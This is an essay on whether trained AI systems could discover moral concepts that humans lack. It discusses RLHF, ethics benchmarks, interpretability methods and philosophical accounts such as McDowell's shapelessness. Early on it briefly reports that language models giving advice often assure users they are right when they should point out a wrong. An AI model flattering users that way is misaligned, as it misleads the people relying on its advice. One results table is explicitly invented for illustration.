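AlphaZero could use the results of its games to form concepts that people lack. Moral decisions have no agreed score, which makes ethics an extreme case of the verifier gap, the lack of a reliable way to check whether a system's output is right.

Developers often use human approval instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to give such answers. Suppose eight out of ten raters prefer an answer that uses familiar moral categories, while two prefer one that draws an unfamiliar distinction. Training will favour the familiar answer, even if the two raters have noticed something important.

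This doesn't rule out every new concept, because raters can recognise an idea they had never thought of if an answer explains it well. But approval also rewards answers that people like to hear. Lu notes that language models giving advice often assure users that they are in the right when the models should point out a wrong.

People's approval is also a poor test of whether a system's moral judgments are better than theirs. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) cites a finding by Aharoni and colleagues that people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning as better than other people's. This shows that a model can produce moral arguments that people find impressive, but not that those arguments contain anything the raters would have missed.

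MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises a broader criticism by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov. They consider training on human feedback, crowdsourced moral judgements and constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles. They argue that none of these methods gives enough reason to think the system's answer to a moral question is right when people reasonably disagree about it.

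LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark is a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A system could score well by matching the most popular choices, but this would show only that it agreed with the players. Philosophers designed such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, not to provide questions with correct answers.

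LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers who treat such a score as a measure of ethics are assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. This is a fair objection to a benchmark that claims to measure ethics, but not to one that claims only to measure agreement with a group of people. Either kind of benchmark could lower a system's score for detecting something the group had missed.

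They also argue that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because the world produces too many rare situations to test. This argument is weaker, because tests in every field cover only a sample of cases and can still be informative.

### Possible substitutes for a score

A system could look for groupings of cases that predict suffering. In the early 1970s, records of women's resignations and illnesses might have shown that incidents their employers considered unrelated had similar effects. An advantage of this approach is that people can suffer from something before anyone has a concept of it, as Carmita Wood did when she developed chronic pain.

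But suffering is different from wrongdoing. A necessary operation can hurt without wronging anyone, while someone who never discovers a betrayal may not suffer from it. A grouping that predicted suffering might therefore be medical or economic instead of moral. Reports of suffering are also incomplete, because people hide or get used to some of their suffering, and animals can't describe theirs.

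Another possible standard is coherence. Philosophers often adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a process John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A system could do this with far more cases than a person could consider, and might find that one new distinction resolved many apparent conflicts. Railton's polls provide a small example, in which the idea of a trustworthy person made sense of five answers that had seemed inconsistent.

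However, a system can make any set of judgements coherent by putting each awkward case in a category of its own. Requiring simple principles would prevent this, but a bad principle can also be simple and coherent, such as "always obey the king". Coherence also doesn't settle which belief to give up when two conflict. Zell Kravinsky's argument about kidney donation exposed such a conflict without resolving it.

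A system could also judge moral concepts by how well they help people live together. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton says that ethics can't be reduced to sampling opinion, because average opinion has changed greatly over the past 200 or 300 years and seems to have improved in some ways. He suggests looking instead at whether moral practices help solve real problems. For example, everyone has a reason to accept positive-sum solutions, in which cooperation leaves all parties better off.

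Suppose that arrangement A gives three people 3 units of benefit each, while arrangement B gives two of them 10 each and takes 5 from the other:

| Arrangement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15 |

B has the higher total, but only A benefits everyone. If the people comparing the arrangements don't count person 3, B looks better for everyone they do count, just as slavery could look like a success to slave owners. Success can't replace a moral standard, because someone first has to decide whose benefits and losses count, which is one of the questions people have most often got wrong.

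Of these substitutes, suffering seems the most promising source of new concepts, because it provides evidence that doesn't begin with anyone's moral judgement. Coherence and successful cooperation are more useful for testing a concept that someone has already proposed.

### Whether there is anything to discover

For a moral realist, a new moral concept could be a discovery, because it might pick out a difference between right and wrong acts that existed before anyone noticed it. But it is hard to explain how a machine that learned about morality from people would detect a difference that people had missed.

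Evolutionary debunking arguments make the difficulty worse. They start from the premise that natural selection shaped human moral judgements to help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those judgements were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that these arguments challenge even how researchers state the problem of aligning AI with the right values. For a realist, the arguments make it more likely that people lack some important moral concepts, but they also weaken the reason to trust a machine that learned from human judgements.

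Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of a suitable procedure, such as the principles people would agree to under fair conditions. No one has worked out everything such a procedure implies, so a machine might find a distinction that people would accept under those conditions but have never considered. But if the procedure depends on human agreement, a concept that people could never understand would have no place in morality.

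Others think that people invented morality. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective moral values don't exist, and that ordinary moral claims are false because they assume such values. On this view, a machine would have no moral facts to discover, but it could still invent a moral concept. People could judge the invention by its effects on their lives, as they might judge a new legal concept.

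Some philosophers think that moral judgements express emotions or attitudes instead of stating facts. Lu points out that this view would be hard to apply to a machine that reasoned about morality without having emotions. The machine's grouping of cases could still be useful to people, who might feel differently about the cases once they saw what the cases had in common. The machine would then supply the descriptive part of the new concept, and people would supply the evaluation.

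The conclusion of the argument from analogy is only that a machine could form a moral concept, and none of these views rules that out. They differ on what would make the concept a good one.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton, a realist, argues that people don't need to settle this disagreement before building systems that learn about ethics. Most moral theories require people to be impartial, to treat similar cases alike, and not to treat others merely as means. People can use these shared requirements to reject some bad concepts, such as one that classes two identical acts differently. The requirements are less helpful for choosing between new concepts, because any two real cases differ in many ways, and the principle of treating similar cases alike doesn't specify which differences matter.

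### Proposals for finding new moral concepts

A few researchers have directly proposed that AI could find moral concepts beyond human ones. In *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, Waldner (2025) imagines a many-dimensional space containing all moral distinctions, and describes human moral reasoning as a compressed version of it, biased towards survival. Waldner tentatively suggests looking for the missing parts using, for example, sparse autoencoders and text from many cultures.

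Suppose three numbers describe everything that matters morally about an act, but people notice only the first two. The acts (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would look the same to them. A system that learned only from their judgements would receive (2, 1) for both acts and could not work out the third number. If people in one culture noticed the first two numbers and people in another noticed the last two, a system that learned from both could combine all three. Waldner therefore has a good reason to use text from many cultures, but each number would already be familiar to somebody, so the result would be a new combination of human concepts.

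Text also contains descriptions of what happened, which could include the third number even if nobody thought it mattered. But those descriptions also include a vast number of morally irrelevant details, so the system would still need a reason to treat the third number as morally relevant.

Zgliczyński-Cuber calls a similar proposal the ethical resonance hypothesis. The hypothesis is that suitably designed AI systems could compare moral thinking from different cultures and periods to identify moral patterns that people can't see. The system would first find regularities in moral cases, then derive rules from them, and finally look for "meta-patterns" that connect different sets of rules. A meta-pattern would have to appear in different cultures, be internally coherent, apply to new kinds of cases and remain stable over time.

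Some of these requirements would favour familiar ideas over new ones. Two proposed measures are the proportion of ethical systems in which a pattern appears and how well the pattern predicts people's judgements. For much of history, the acceptance of slavery would have scored well on both, while Gregory of Nyssa's condemnation of it would have scored badly. A pattern could appear in many cultures without anyone having noticed it, but a system that found it would be describing a concept people already used, much like the pattern in Railton's polls.

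There is also little evidence for the hypothesis. Zgliczyński-Cuber points to unexpected abilities in large models and to results in mathematics and science, but accepts that extending these to ethics is hypothetical. The full design would need a system that could repeatedly examine its own moral reasoning, and Zgliczyński-Cuber says none exists. The practical alternative is to have one program propose moral ideas and another check them. The checker could find contradictions, but it would need some moral standard to tell whether a consistent idea was good.

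Lu makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence (AI that outperforms everyone at a very wide range of tasks) could discover new classes of value. It could do this by testing starting points other than concepts such as rights, duties and utility, which people may assume cover everything that matters morally. It might also simulate how very different minds experience the world and build an ethics that included them. Simulating other minds gives a better idea of where a new moral concept could come from, because human concepts developed mainly to deal with human lives.

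Lu claims only that this could happen, not that it will. According to Lu, current language models can't do moral reasoning at all, because they produce moral judgements by predicting words and can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. That seems too dismissive now that such models have proved major mathematical theorems. But a proof starts from agreed axioms, so success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can find the right moral principles.

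### Values measured in language models

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, studied moral change by training language models to represent people of the past. They made two models for each century from the 13th to the 21st by further training versions of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from that century. They hoped that AI systems could learn how moral progress happens instead of making today's moral mistakes permanent.

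To measure a model's values, the researchers asked it 5,104 questions. They took 1,868 of these from existing moral dilemmas and questionnaires, then added new wordings and scenarios. The answers gave each model a score on 19 dimensions, such as how it chooses between moral rules when they conflict. They then compared two models' lists of scores, *a* and *b*, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

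Here ‖a‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two models with the same scores have a similarity of 1, even if they differ on everything the questions don't cover.

A concept outside the 19 dimensions could affect the scores, but the effect would look like a change in familiar values. The scores come from the models' answers, not their activations, so they don't identify the internal distinctions behind those answers. Qiu and colleagues add that researchers still disagree about whether language models have consistent moral tendencies.

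The researchers then tested whether a system could anticipate later values. One method continued the trend between two centuries in a straight line:

predicted next value = 2 × (latest value) − (previous value)

For example, suppose the strength of people's preference for one answer over another rose from 0.2 in one century to 0.5 in the next. The method would predict 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the century after that.

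The benefit of these forecasts depended on how the researchers trained the models. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, forecasting raised the best score for matching later values from 23.3 to 29.5. With direct preference optimization, a simpler way of training on the same kind of comparisons, the best of these forecasts scored 30.1, less than the 31.7 scored by following the latest values. The researchers call these results exploratory, and their historical models could reproduce past trends in values only to a limited extent.

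Even accurate forecasts would not amount to new moral concepts, because the method assumes that people in every century compare the same pairs of answers. It can predict that a preference will strengthen or weaken, but it can't propose an answer that nobody had considered. Qiu and colleagues describe producing new moral concepts, instead of just amplifying existing ones, as a key challenge for methods based on data, and suggest that AI systems that help with moral philosophy might do better. Such systems could follow arguments further than people have, although Gregory's sermon shows that an argument can reach a radical moral conclusion without any new concept.

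The historical models can't show whether a system would form later moral concepts by itself, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. A better test would be to train a model from scratch on text written before 1975, then check whether it grouped incidents of sexual harassment together. Success would show only that the model could rediscover a concept people now have, but it would be much better evidence than an analogy with chess.

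### Experiences missing from the data

Such a model might fail because so few people had written about the experience. The women who named sexual harassment had never before told anyone about their own experiences of it. People who lack a concept for something that happens to them are likely to leave few clear records of it, so data may be scarcest where a new moral concept would be most useful.

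Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, argue that current systems often hide such gaps. They use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which a model erases or misrepresents a group's experience because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret that experience. Their example is a set of imagined group selfies from different periods of history, made with the image generator Midjourney. Native Americans and Japanese warriors grin at the camera like modern Americans, and Spanish conquistadors smile beside the Aztecs.

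This example comes from a blog post, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it illustrates how a model can fill a gap in its data with a familiar pattern instead of revealing the gap. Employers did much the same when they described sexual harassment as bad manners.

Kay and colleagues also cite a more systematic comparison by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 about particular airstrikes in different languages. On average, it gave lower death tolls for Turkish strikes on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the questions were about facts, not moral judgement. Still, the comparison shows that a model's account of the same event can depend on whose language the question is in.

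Kay and colleagues also think that generative AI could help people develop new concepts for their experiences. A system that talked privately with many people could compare accounts they had never shared with one another, much as Lin Farley's students compared theirs in class. But it would depend on what people could tell it. Thousands of people who, like Wood, could say only that their reasons were "personal" would have given it very little to compare.

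## How would anyone recognise an unfamiliar moral concept inside a machine?

If a trained system formed a moral concept that people lack, researchers looking inside it would find only a pattern in its activations. They would have to ask whether the pattern is a concept, whether it is new to people, and whether it is moral. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A pattern that is active on unrelated scraps of text isn't a concept. A pattern that represents cruelty stands for a moral concept that people already have, while the idea behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice may be partly new but isn't moral.

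Schut and colleagues studied a version of AlphaZero trained only on chess, so they could assume that the concepts they found were about chess. Because a language model deals with almost every subject, researchers would need a separate test for whether one of its concepts is moral.

### The chess procedure applied to morality

Researchers could adapt the chess procedure to search for moral concepts. One hypothetical version, which nobody appears to have tried, would use a language model that reads a short description of an act and rates how acceptable the act is.

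Researchers would start with matched cases, pairs that seem alike in every known moral respect but that the model rates differently. In chess, AlphaZero's search supplied similar pairs, since each chosen line came with inferior lines from the same position. AlphaZero's results also gave researchers a reason to trust its choices. A model's moral ratings have no such record, so a difference in ratings might reflect a real moral difference, a prejudice in the training text or an irrelevant word. Researchers who wrote the cases themselves might also never vary a feature they hadn't noticed. Searching a large collection of real cases would reduce this problem.

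Next, the researchers would look for the simplest vector that gives the lower-rated case in each pair a higher score. There is some reason to expect such vectors to exist. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that familiar moral concepts correspond to separable directions in language models, and that altering these directions shifts the models' moral outputs.

A vector also has to work on cases that the researchers did not use to find it. Schut and colleagues checked this with chess concepts that people had already labelled. For concepts about which pieces were on the board, the inequalities held on 99% of the test data at layer 19, and about ten examples were often enough to find a good vector. For the more complicated concepts in Stockfish's formulas, they held on 76%. Moral cases would be harder because written descriptions differ in length, style and vocabulary,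 and a vector could pick up any of these instead of the moral concept.

The researchers would then strengthen the vector inside the model to see whether the ratings changed. In chess, they could also check whether strengthening a familiar concept helped AlphaZero solve puzzles with known solutions. A change in moral ratings would show that the vector affects the model's judgements, but not whether the new judgements were better.

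To look for something new, the researchers would remove whatever known moral concepts could explain:

remainder = v − (closest combination of the known concepts' vectors)

Suppose a toy model has three activations, with cruelty as (1, 0, 0), dishonesty as (0, 1, 0) and the vector *v* as (2, 1, 2). The closest combination of the two known concepts is (2, 1, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The squared length is 9 for *v* and 4 for the remainder, so the known concepts account for 5/9 of *v*'s squared length, or about 56%.

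The other 44% would not have to be a new concept. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found directions in small language models for six familiar moral concerns, including care, fairness and authority, and for dilemmas in which two of these concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony.

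The directions for the two concerns explained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as a mismatched pair did, but they left most of it unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the rest as the model's representation of the conflict itself. Some of it may be noise, because each concern's direction has 2,048 dimensions but came from only 32 pairs of sentences. Either way, counting the unexplained part as a new moral concept would be a mistake, because people already understand such dilemmas.

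Human knowledge of chess is better recorded than human moral concepts. Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, but nobody has a complete list of human moral concepts. Researchers working from an incomplete list could mistake a concept familiar in another culture for a new one.

The cases that scored highest on the remainder would be the prototypes. For chess concepts visible in a single position, Schut and colleagues used the top 2.5% of positions. The grandmasters' puzzles came with AlphaZero's calculations, which a player could follow to see why a move was good, but a moral prototype would come with little more than the model's rating.

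Finally, people would study the prototypes and predict which new cases score highly on the remainder. A control group would study the same number of cases chosen with a random vector. Chess ratings showed which people were most likely to know every existing idea, but there is no such rating for moral understanding, so the researchers would need participants from many backgrounds, including people who had lived through situations like those in the cases.

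### Withholding a known concept

Before relying on this procedure, the researchers could test whether it recovers a concept they already know. They might leave exploitation, roughly taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, off the list of known concepts. One matched pair might then describe two landlords who honestly and legally raise the rent by the same amount, but one has just learned that their tenant is too ill to move. If the procedure works, the remainder should pick out exploitation.

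The table gives invented results for 200 new cases. Independent raters judged that half involve exploitation, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Measure | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vector left after removing known concepts | 35% | 6% |
| Cases the remainder sorts correctly | 172 (86%) | 108 (54%) |
| Average score of people who studied the prototypes | 78% | 57% |
| Average score of the control group | 55% | 56% |

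In the passing case, the remainder agrees with the raters far more often than chance, and the prototypes raise people's scores by 23 percentage points. In the failing case, the remainder agrees with them only slightly more often than chance, and the prototypes raise scores by one point.

The failure could happen even if the model represents exploitation well. Coercion, deception and unfairness are still on the list, and a combination of them might reproduce most of the missing concept. Parisini and colleagues' mathematical analysis of missing concepts similarly separates the missing information that known concepts can recover from the information they can't. Removing the known concepts would leave only the part they can't recover.

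A procedure that failed in this way might also have missed the concept of sexual harassment, because people could explain it in familiar terms. The procedure could therefore most easily discard the new moral concepts that people are most likely to understand.

Parisini and colleagues ran a simpler test of this kind by withholding intensity from a model that detected sarcastic headlines. Their measure of frustration depended on the model's predictions, and the model had learned from headlines already labelled as sarcastic or not. Researchers could use the same measure with people's moral judgements as the labels, but it would then give little weight to a distinction those people had missed.

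One success would not prove much, so the researchers should withhold many concepts in turn. If the procedure recovered 16 out of 20, a later search that found nothing new would be reasonably good evidence that there was little the procedure could find, but it would be very weak evidence if the procedure had recovered only four.

Even 20 out of 20 would not guarantee that the procedure could find a concept that people lack. People have written about exploitation for centuries, so a language model has had many chances to learn the concept. Participants also already have the concept, so they only need to recognise it in the prototypes. They might need far more help to learn one that was new to them.

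### Telling moral judgements from other judgements

A vector could pass these tests without being specifically about morality. People judge conduct by many standards. A risky shortcut may be unwise and interrupting a speaker may be rude, but neither has to be immoral. Philosophers call all these standards normative, because they concern what people should do, think or feel.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested whether the parts of a language model that affect its moral judgements are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases, some of which differed morally, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child, while others differed in prudence, etiquette, artistic quality or the quality of evidence. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the study's hypotheses, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on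 which the raters largely agreed.

The researchers then studied attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. In each of 14 models, they examined the ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the other normative pairs. Without that word, their share on moral pairs was 0.90 times as large.

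Removing the heads took away 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios on a standard ethics benchmark, while removing ten random heads took away 1% to 3%. But the heads were part of a general system for evaluation, and most of the sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral responded mainly to the word "morally". A component that affects a model's moral answers therefore doesn't necessarily represent something moral.

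The models did contain some information about which standard applied. After seeing five examples, they chose the raters' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts. In eight models, the researchers also removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with another standard's direction. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11% and affected other preferences less or not at all.

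The hypothetical procedure would need similar controls. However, Liga and colleagues relied on people to say which differences were moral, and people might misclassify a concept they lack. Employers in the 1970s called sexual harassment bad manners, so raters then might have classed it as etiquette. To avoid this kind of mistake, researchers would need an account of what makes a concept moral that goes beyond how people currently classify cases.

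### Moral because of its role

One account is that a concept is moral because of how it guides action, blame and feeling. People who judge an act wrong usually have some motive to avoid it, blame others who do it, and feel guilty if they do it themselves. The philosopher Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) develops a similar view for normative concepts in general. Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from the use of other words.

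An advantage of this view is that it allows a concept to be normative even if it is mistaken. Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, gives Eklund's example of "lewd", a word people use to condemn behaviour even if the behaviour isn't bad. Similarly, researchers could recognise a machine's concept as moral without first deciding whether the machine's judgements were right.

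Researchers could look for such a role by strengthening the vector and seeing what changed besides the ratings. If the model controlled an agent, they could check whether the agent avoided the acts in question, blamed people for them or recommended an apology. These effects would be better evidence than a change in ratings, but a language model might produce words of blame just because people often write them in such situations. If moral concepts require feelings such as guilt, researchers would face the much harder problem of whether the system feels anything.

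Two concepts can also have the same role but apply to different acts. Eklund imagines a community whose word "ought" guides its members just as ours guides us, but applies to different acts. Eklund writes their concept as "ought*". The members could know what they ought* to do while doing things we find abhorrent.

Suppose a machine has a concept that plays the role of wrongness but also covers damage to a lifeless landscape that affects no person or animal. The machine may have our concept of wrongness and an unusual opinion about landscapes, or it may have a different concept, wrongness*. Its ratings and actions could be the same in both cases, so researchers could mistake a new opinion for a new concept.

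If a concept's role determines what it applies to, the machine and people are judging the same thing, and at least one side is mistaken about landscapes. If role leaves this open, both sides could be right about different things. Eklund gives reasons to doubt that role is enough. Many theories also consider what causes people to use a word, or the ordinary beliefs they associate with it. It is also unclear how a concept's influence on action could determine which acts it describes.

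Even if role were enough, another community could have normative concepts with no close counterparts among ours. Their concepts would still be alternatives to ours for deciding how to act. Such a concept would be especially hard to recognise in a machine, because researchers would be looking for a role they already knew.

Eklund's main target is ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. The difficulty is that when people ask which concept they ought to use, the word "ought" already favours their own. The other community can ask which concept it ought* to use and get the opposite answer. An ardent realist could reply that only one of the competing concepts corresponds to anything real. Drake objects that this reply rests on a speculative assumption, and that ardent realists also want the privileged concept to be ours. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent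 Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that letting role determine what a concept applies to does nothing to secure ardent realism.

Researchers could identify a moral concept by its role without resolving this dispute. They would know that the machine's concept competes with human ones, but would need other reasons to accept or reject it.

### Moral only from the inside

The philosopher John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives a reason to think that nobody could recognise a moral concept just by studying the cases it covers. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. McDowell argues that, even so, cruel acts need not all share a feature that people could describe without using moral or other evaluative terms.

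Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes an example from the philosopher Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to make fun of someone who is easily hurt or to leave a person off a guest list, but the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) makes a similar point about tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed or to interrupt someone who is about to make an embarrassing mistake.

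Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. Cruel acts do have something in common, but only people who share the evaluative outlook behind the concept can see what it is. An outsider could study a long list of cruel acts and still fail to identify new ones reliably. A new word for the shared feature might not help because, according to McDowell, people might be able to learn it only if they had already mastered the word "cruel".

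If McDowell is right, a statistical pattern alone could not show that a machine's concept is moral. To someone outside the relevant outlook, the prototypes would look like an arbitrary collection, much like the features that experts class as noise. People might still learn to match the machine's answers by using some superficial clue, such as whether money changes hands, without seeing anything right or wrong in the acts.

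The participants would have to come to see why the cases matter, which is itself a moral judgement. Researchers should therefore ask them to explain their answers, and include cases where superficial clues are misleading. The explanations and the answers to those cases would be better evidence than a high score alone, although people can invent moral reasons for an arbitrary grouping.

Language models learn to distinguish cruel acts from kind ones through statistical training, but this doesn't refute McDowell. The text they learn from is full of human evaluations, so they aren't outsiders in his sense. A fairer test would train a system only on descriptions without evaluative language, then give it examples of cruel acts labelled with a meaningless word. If it could reliably identify new cases of cruelty, that would be evidence against shapelessness, even if nobody could state the pattern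 it had found. Väyrynen points out that a concept can follow a pattern too complicated for people to express and still not be shapeless.

### Replies to McDowell

Some philosophers think that the cases a moral concept covers must share a pattern. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes how ordinary information changes a moral judgement. Someone who learns that an act broke a promise may think it was wrong, then change their mind on learning that it saved a life. They may change it back if they learn that many more people died as a result.

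Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that concepts apply to things because of how they are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument. A related objection is that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so there must be some pattern to learn. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who defends a view close to McDowell's, has suggested that neural networks might help explain how people learn the difference between right and wrong.

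Another reply accepts that outsiders would struggle but gives a less radical explanation. On one analysis that Roberts discusses, calling an act tactful means that it is good because of certain properties to do with concern for other people's feelings, but the word's meaning doesn't specify those properties. They could still form a pattern that people can describe without evaluative terms, though an outsider would be very unlikely to find it. A machine that had studied millions of cases might have a much better chance. Roberts sets out what a defender of shapelessness has to accept and acknowledges that there is no decisive argument for or against shapelessness.

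Väyrynen objects that some non-evaluative concepts raise the same difficulty. "Painful" isn't an evaluative term, but it may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain. Some biological concepts of bodily structure may be similar, because a structure can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes or cells change. If Väyrynen is right, researchers could not conclude that a machine's concept was moral just because it was useful and nobody could describe it in other terms.

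Even if McDowell is wrong, finding the right pattern would not be enough to show that a system has a moral concept. Suppose an act is wrong if and only if it reduces total happiness. A system could then identify every wrong act by predicting its effect on total happiness, without treating any act as something to avoid or condemn. Its grouping would match a moral concept perfectly, but researchers would still need evidence about how the system used that grouping.

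## What would justify adopting a moral concept found by a machine?

If researchers found an unfamiliar moral concept in a trained system and people learned to apply it to new cases, that would not show that people should use it. For centuries, English law classed children as illegitimate if their parents were not married. These children had no automatic right to inherit, and many people looked down on them. Anyone could learn the category from a single sentence and sort new cases almost perfectly. It also helped predict how a child's life would go, largely because people treated these children badly.

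To justify adopting a machine's concept, people would need grounds that did not support the concept of illegitimacy equally well.

### Reasons people can assess for themselves

One justification for adopting a moral concept found by a machine would be a reason that people can assess without the machine. For example, a defender of the concept of sexual harassment could point out that the behaviour drove women out of their jobs. Anyone could check whether this was true and decide how much it mattered. The same scrutiny counts against the concept of illegitimacy, which attaches shame to children for something their parents did.

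If there are good reasons to adopt a concept, it matters much less where the concept came from. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, imagines someone who reads that Pol Pot was responsible for the deaths of millions, in a textbook that is otherwise inaccurate, and judges that he was evil. The reader doesn't know that he was evil, because the textbook is unreliable, but does understand why he was. People could similarly understand why a machine's concept matters even if the machine is often wrong, though they would need to check any facts it relied on.

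People may accept a concept without really assessing the reasons for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the two were equally persuasive. In another of the paper's studies, a language model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its advice. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

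These results suggest that people notice when an argument is terrible but can be persuaded without a good one. If people accepted a machine's concept after reading the argument for it, researchers would still have to find out whether the reasons had convinced them. They could ask people to apply the reasons to a new case, or hide a flaw in the argument and see who noticed.

### Recognition by the people it describes

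Another reason to adopt a concept is that people recognise their own experience in it, as the women in Lin Farley's class did when they compared their jobs. These people have evidence that outsiders lack, so there is good reason to seek their confirmation when a machine has only read about their lives.

But people also recognise themselves in descriptions that fit almost anyone. In a 1948 experiment by the psychologist Bertram Forer, students rated a personality sketch as an accurate description of themselves, although Forer had given them all the same one. To guard against this, researchers could show some people a plausible but false version of the machine's concept. If people recognised themselves in both versions equally often, their recognition would be weak evidence for the concept.

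Recognition gives some support to a concept, but a lack of recognition is only weak evidence against it, because people may have learned to blame themselves for how others treat them.

### Fit with considered judgements

People could also accept a concept because it fits their moral judgements after careful reflection. This is Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which is dominant in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. It usually starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

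Whether reflective equilibrium would support adopting a machine's concept depends on how much people may change their minds. Narrow reflective equilibrium allows only minor changes to their initial judgements, so it favours concepts close to what they already think. Wide reflective equilibrium requires them to consider many principles, arguments and background theories, and lets them revise any judgement. In the philosopher Michael DePaul's radical version, a person may undergo a moral conversion and reject their initial beliefs. This would allow them to adopt a very unfamiliar concept, but it would also allow them to adopt a cruel ideology.

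Rawls also suggested discarding judgements that people make with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to this, in which someone with far-right views feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in them. By discarding these hesitant judgements, this person would lose the ones most likely to correct the rest. New moral concepts often begin with hesitation too. Carmita Wood was uneasy about the professor's behaviour long before she could say what was wrong with it. People testing a new concept should therefore keep hesitant judgements under consideration.

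People might also count the same evidence twice. The philosopher Norman Daniels argued that a background theory adds support to a principle only if the theory rests partly on judgements other than those that already support the principle. Suppose a system learned a concept from people's judgements about 10,000 cases. A good fit between the concept and those judgements would show that the training had worked, but not that the judgements were right. A fit with judgements or theories not used in training would be better evidence.

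### Explaining several wrongs at once

A concept might be worth adopting because it explains several known wrongs at once. For example, the concept of sexual harassment connected a supervisor's demands for sex with the abuse women in mining faced from colleagues. This resembles Cao and Yang's requirement that a concept be useful enough across a family of tasks to justify adding it.

Harmful concepts can also explain many supposed wrongs. A strict code of family honour, for example, gives a single reason to condemn adultery, disobedience to parents and marriage to an outsider, partly by protecting judgements that people should give up. A better test is whether the concept helps people notice another wrong that they can confirm without relying on the concept. The concept of sexual harassment led people to notice that men could be victims too, and those men could describe the harm. An honour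 code might condemn a woman for talking to a stranger, but people who reject the code can find no victim.

### Small and reversible trials

Finally, people could try a concept on a small scale and see what happened. For a year, a few hospitals might use it when reviewing complaints, while similar hospitals carried on as before. If the results were bad, the hospitals using the concept could stop.

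People would still need a standard for judging the results, so a trial doesn't close the verifier gap. Learning the concept could also change the data they use to judge it. Suppose a company has 100 incidents of sexual harassment a year, and employees report 4% of them. After the company teaches its staff the concept of sexual harassment, incidents fall to 60 but employees report half of them. Complaints rise from 4 to 30, so a manager who counted only complaints would think the concept had made things worse.

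Moral concepts are also hard to withdraw. A hospital can cancel a policy based on one, but its staff can't easily go back to seeing their past actions as they did before. A short trial would be safer if it used the concept to raise questions about cases rather than to punish people.

### Past discoveries as test cases

We can judge these grounds by what they would have implied in the past. The table compares the concept of illegitimacy, which most people now reject, with two concepts or claims that people now accept.

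| Ground | Sexual harassment in 1975 | Gregory's condemnation of slavery in 379 | Illegitimacy, historically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons people can assess | Passes | Passes for listeners who shared his faith | Fails, because the children had done nothing wrong |
| Recognition | Passes | Unclear, because slaves left little record of their views | Mixed, because some accepted the shame |
| Narrow reflective equilibrium | Fails for most judges | Fails for most listeners | Passes for most people |
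| Explaining several wrongs | Passes | Mostly fails, because it concerned one practice | Passes by the standards of the time |
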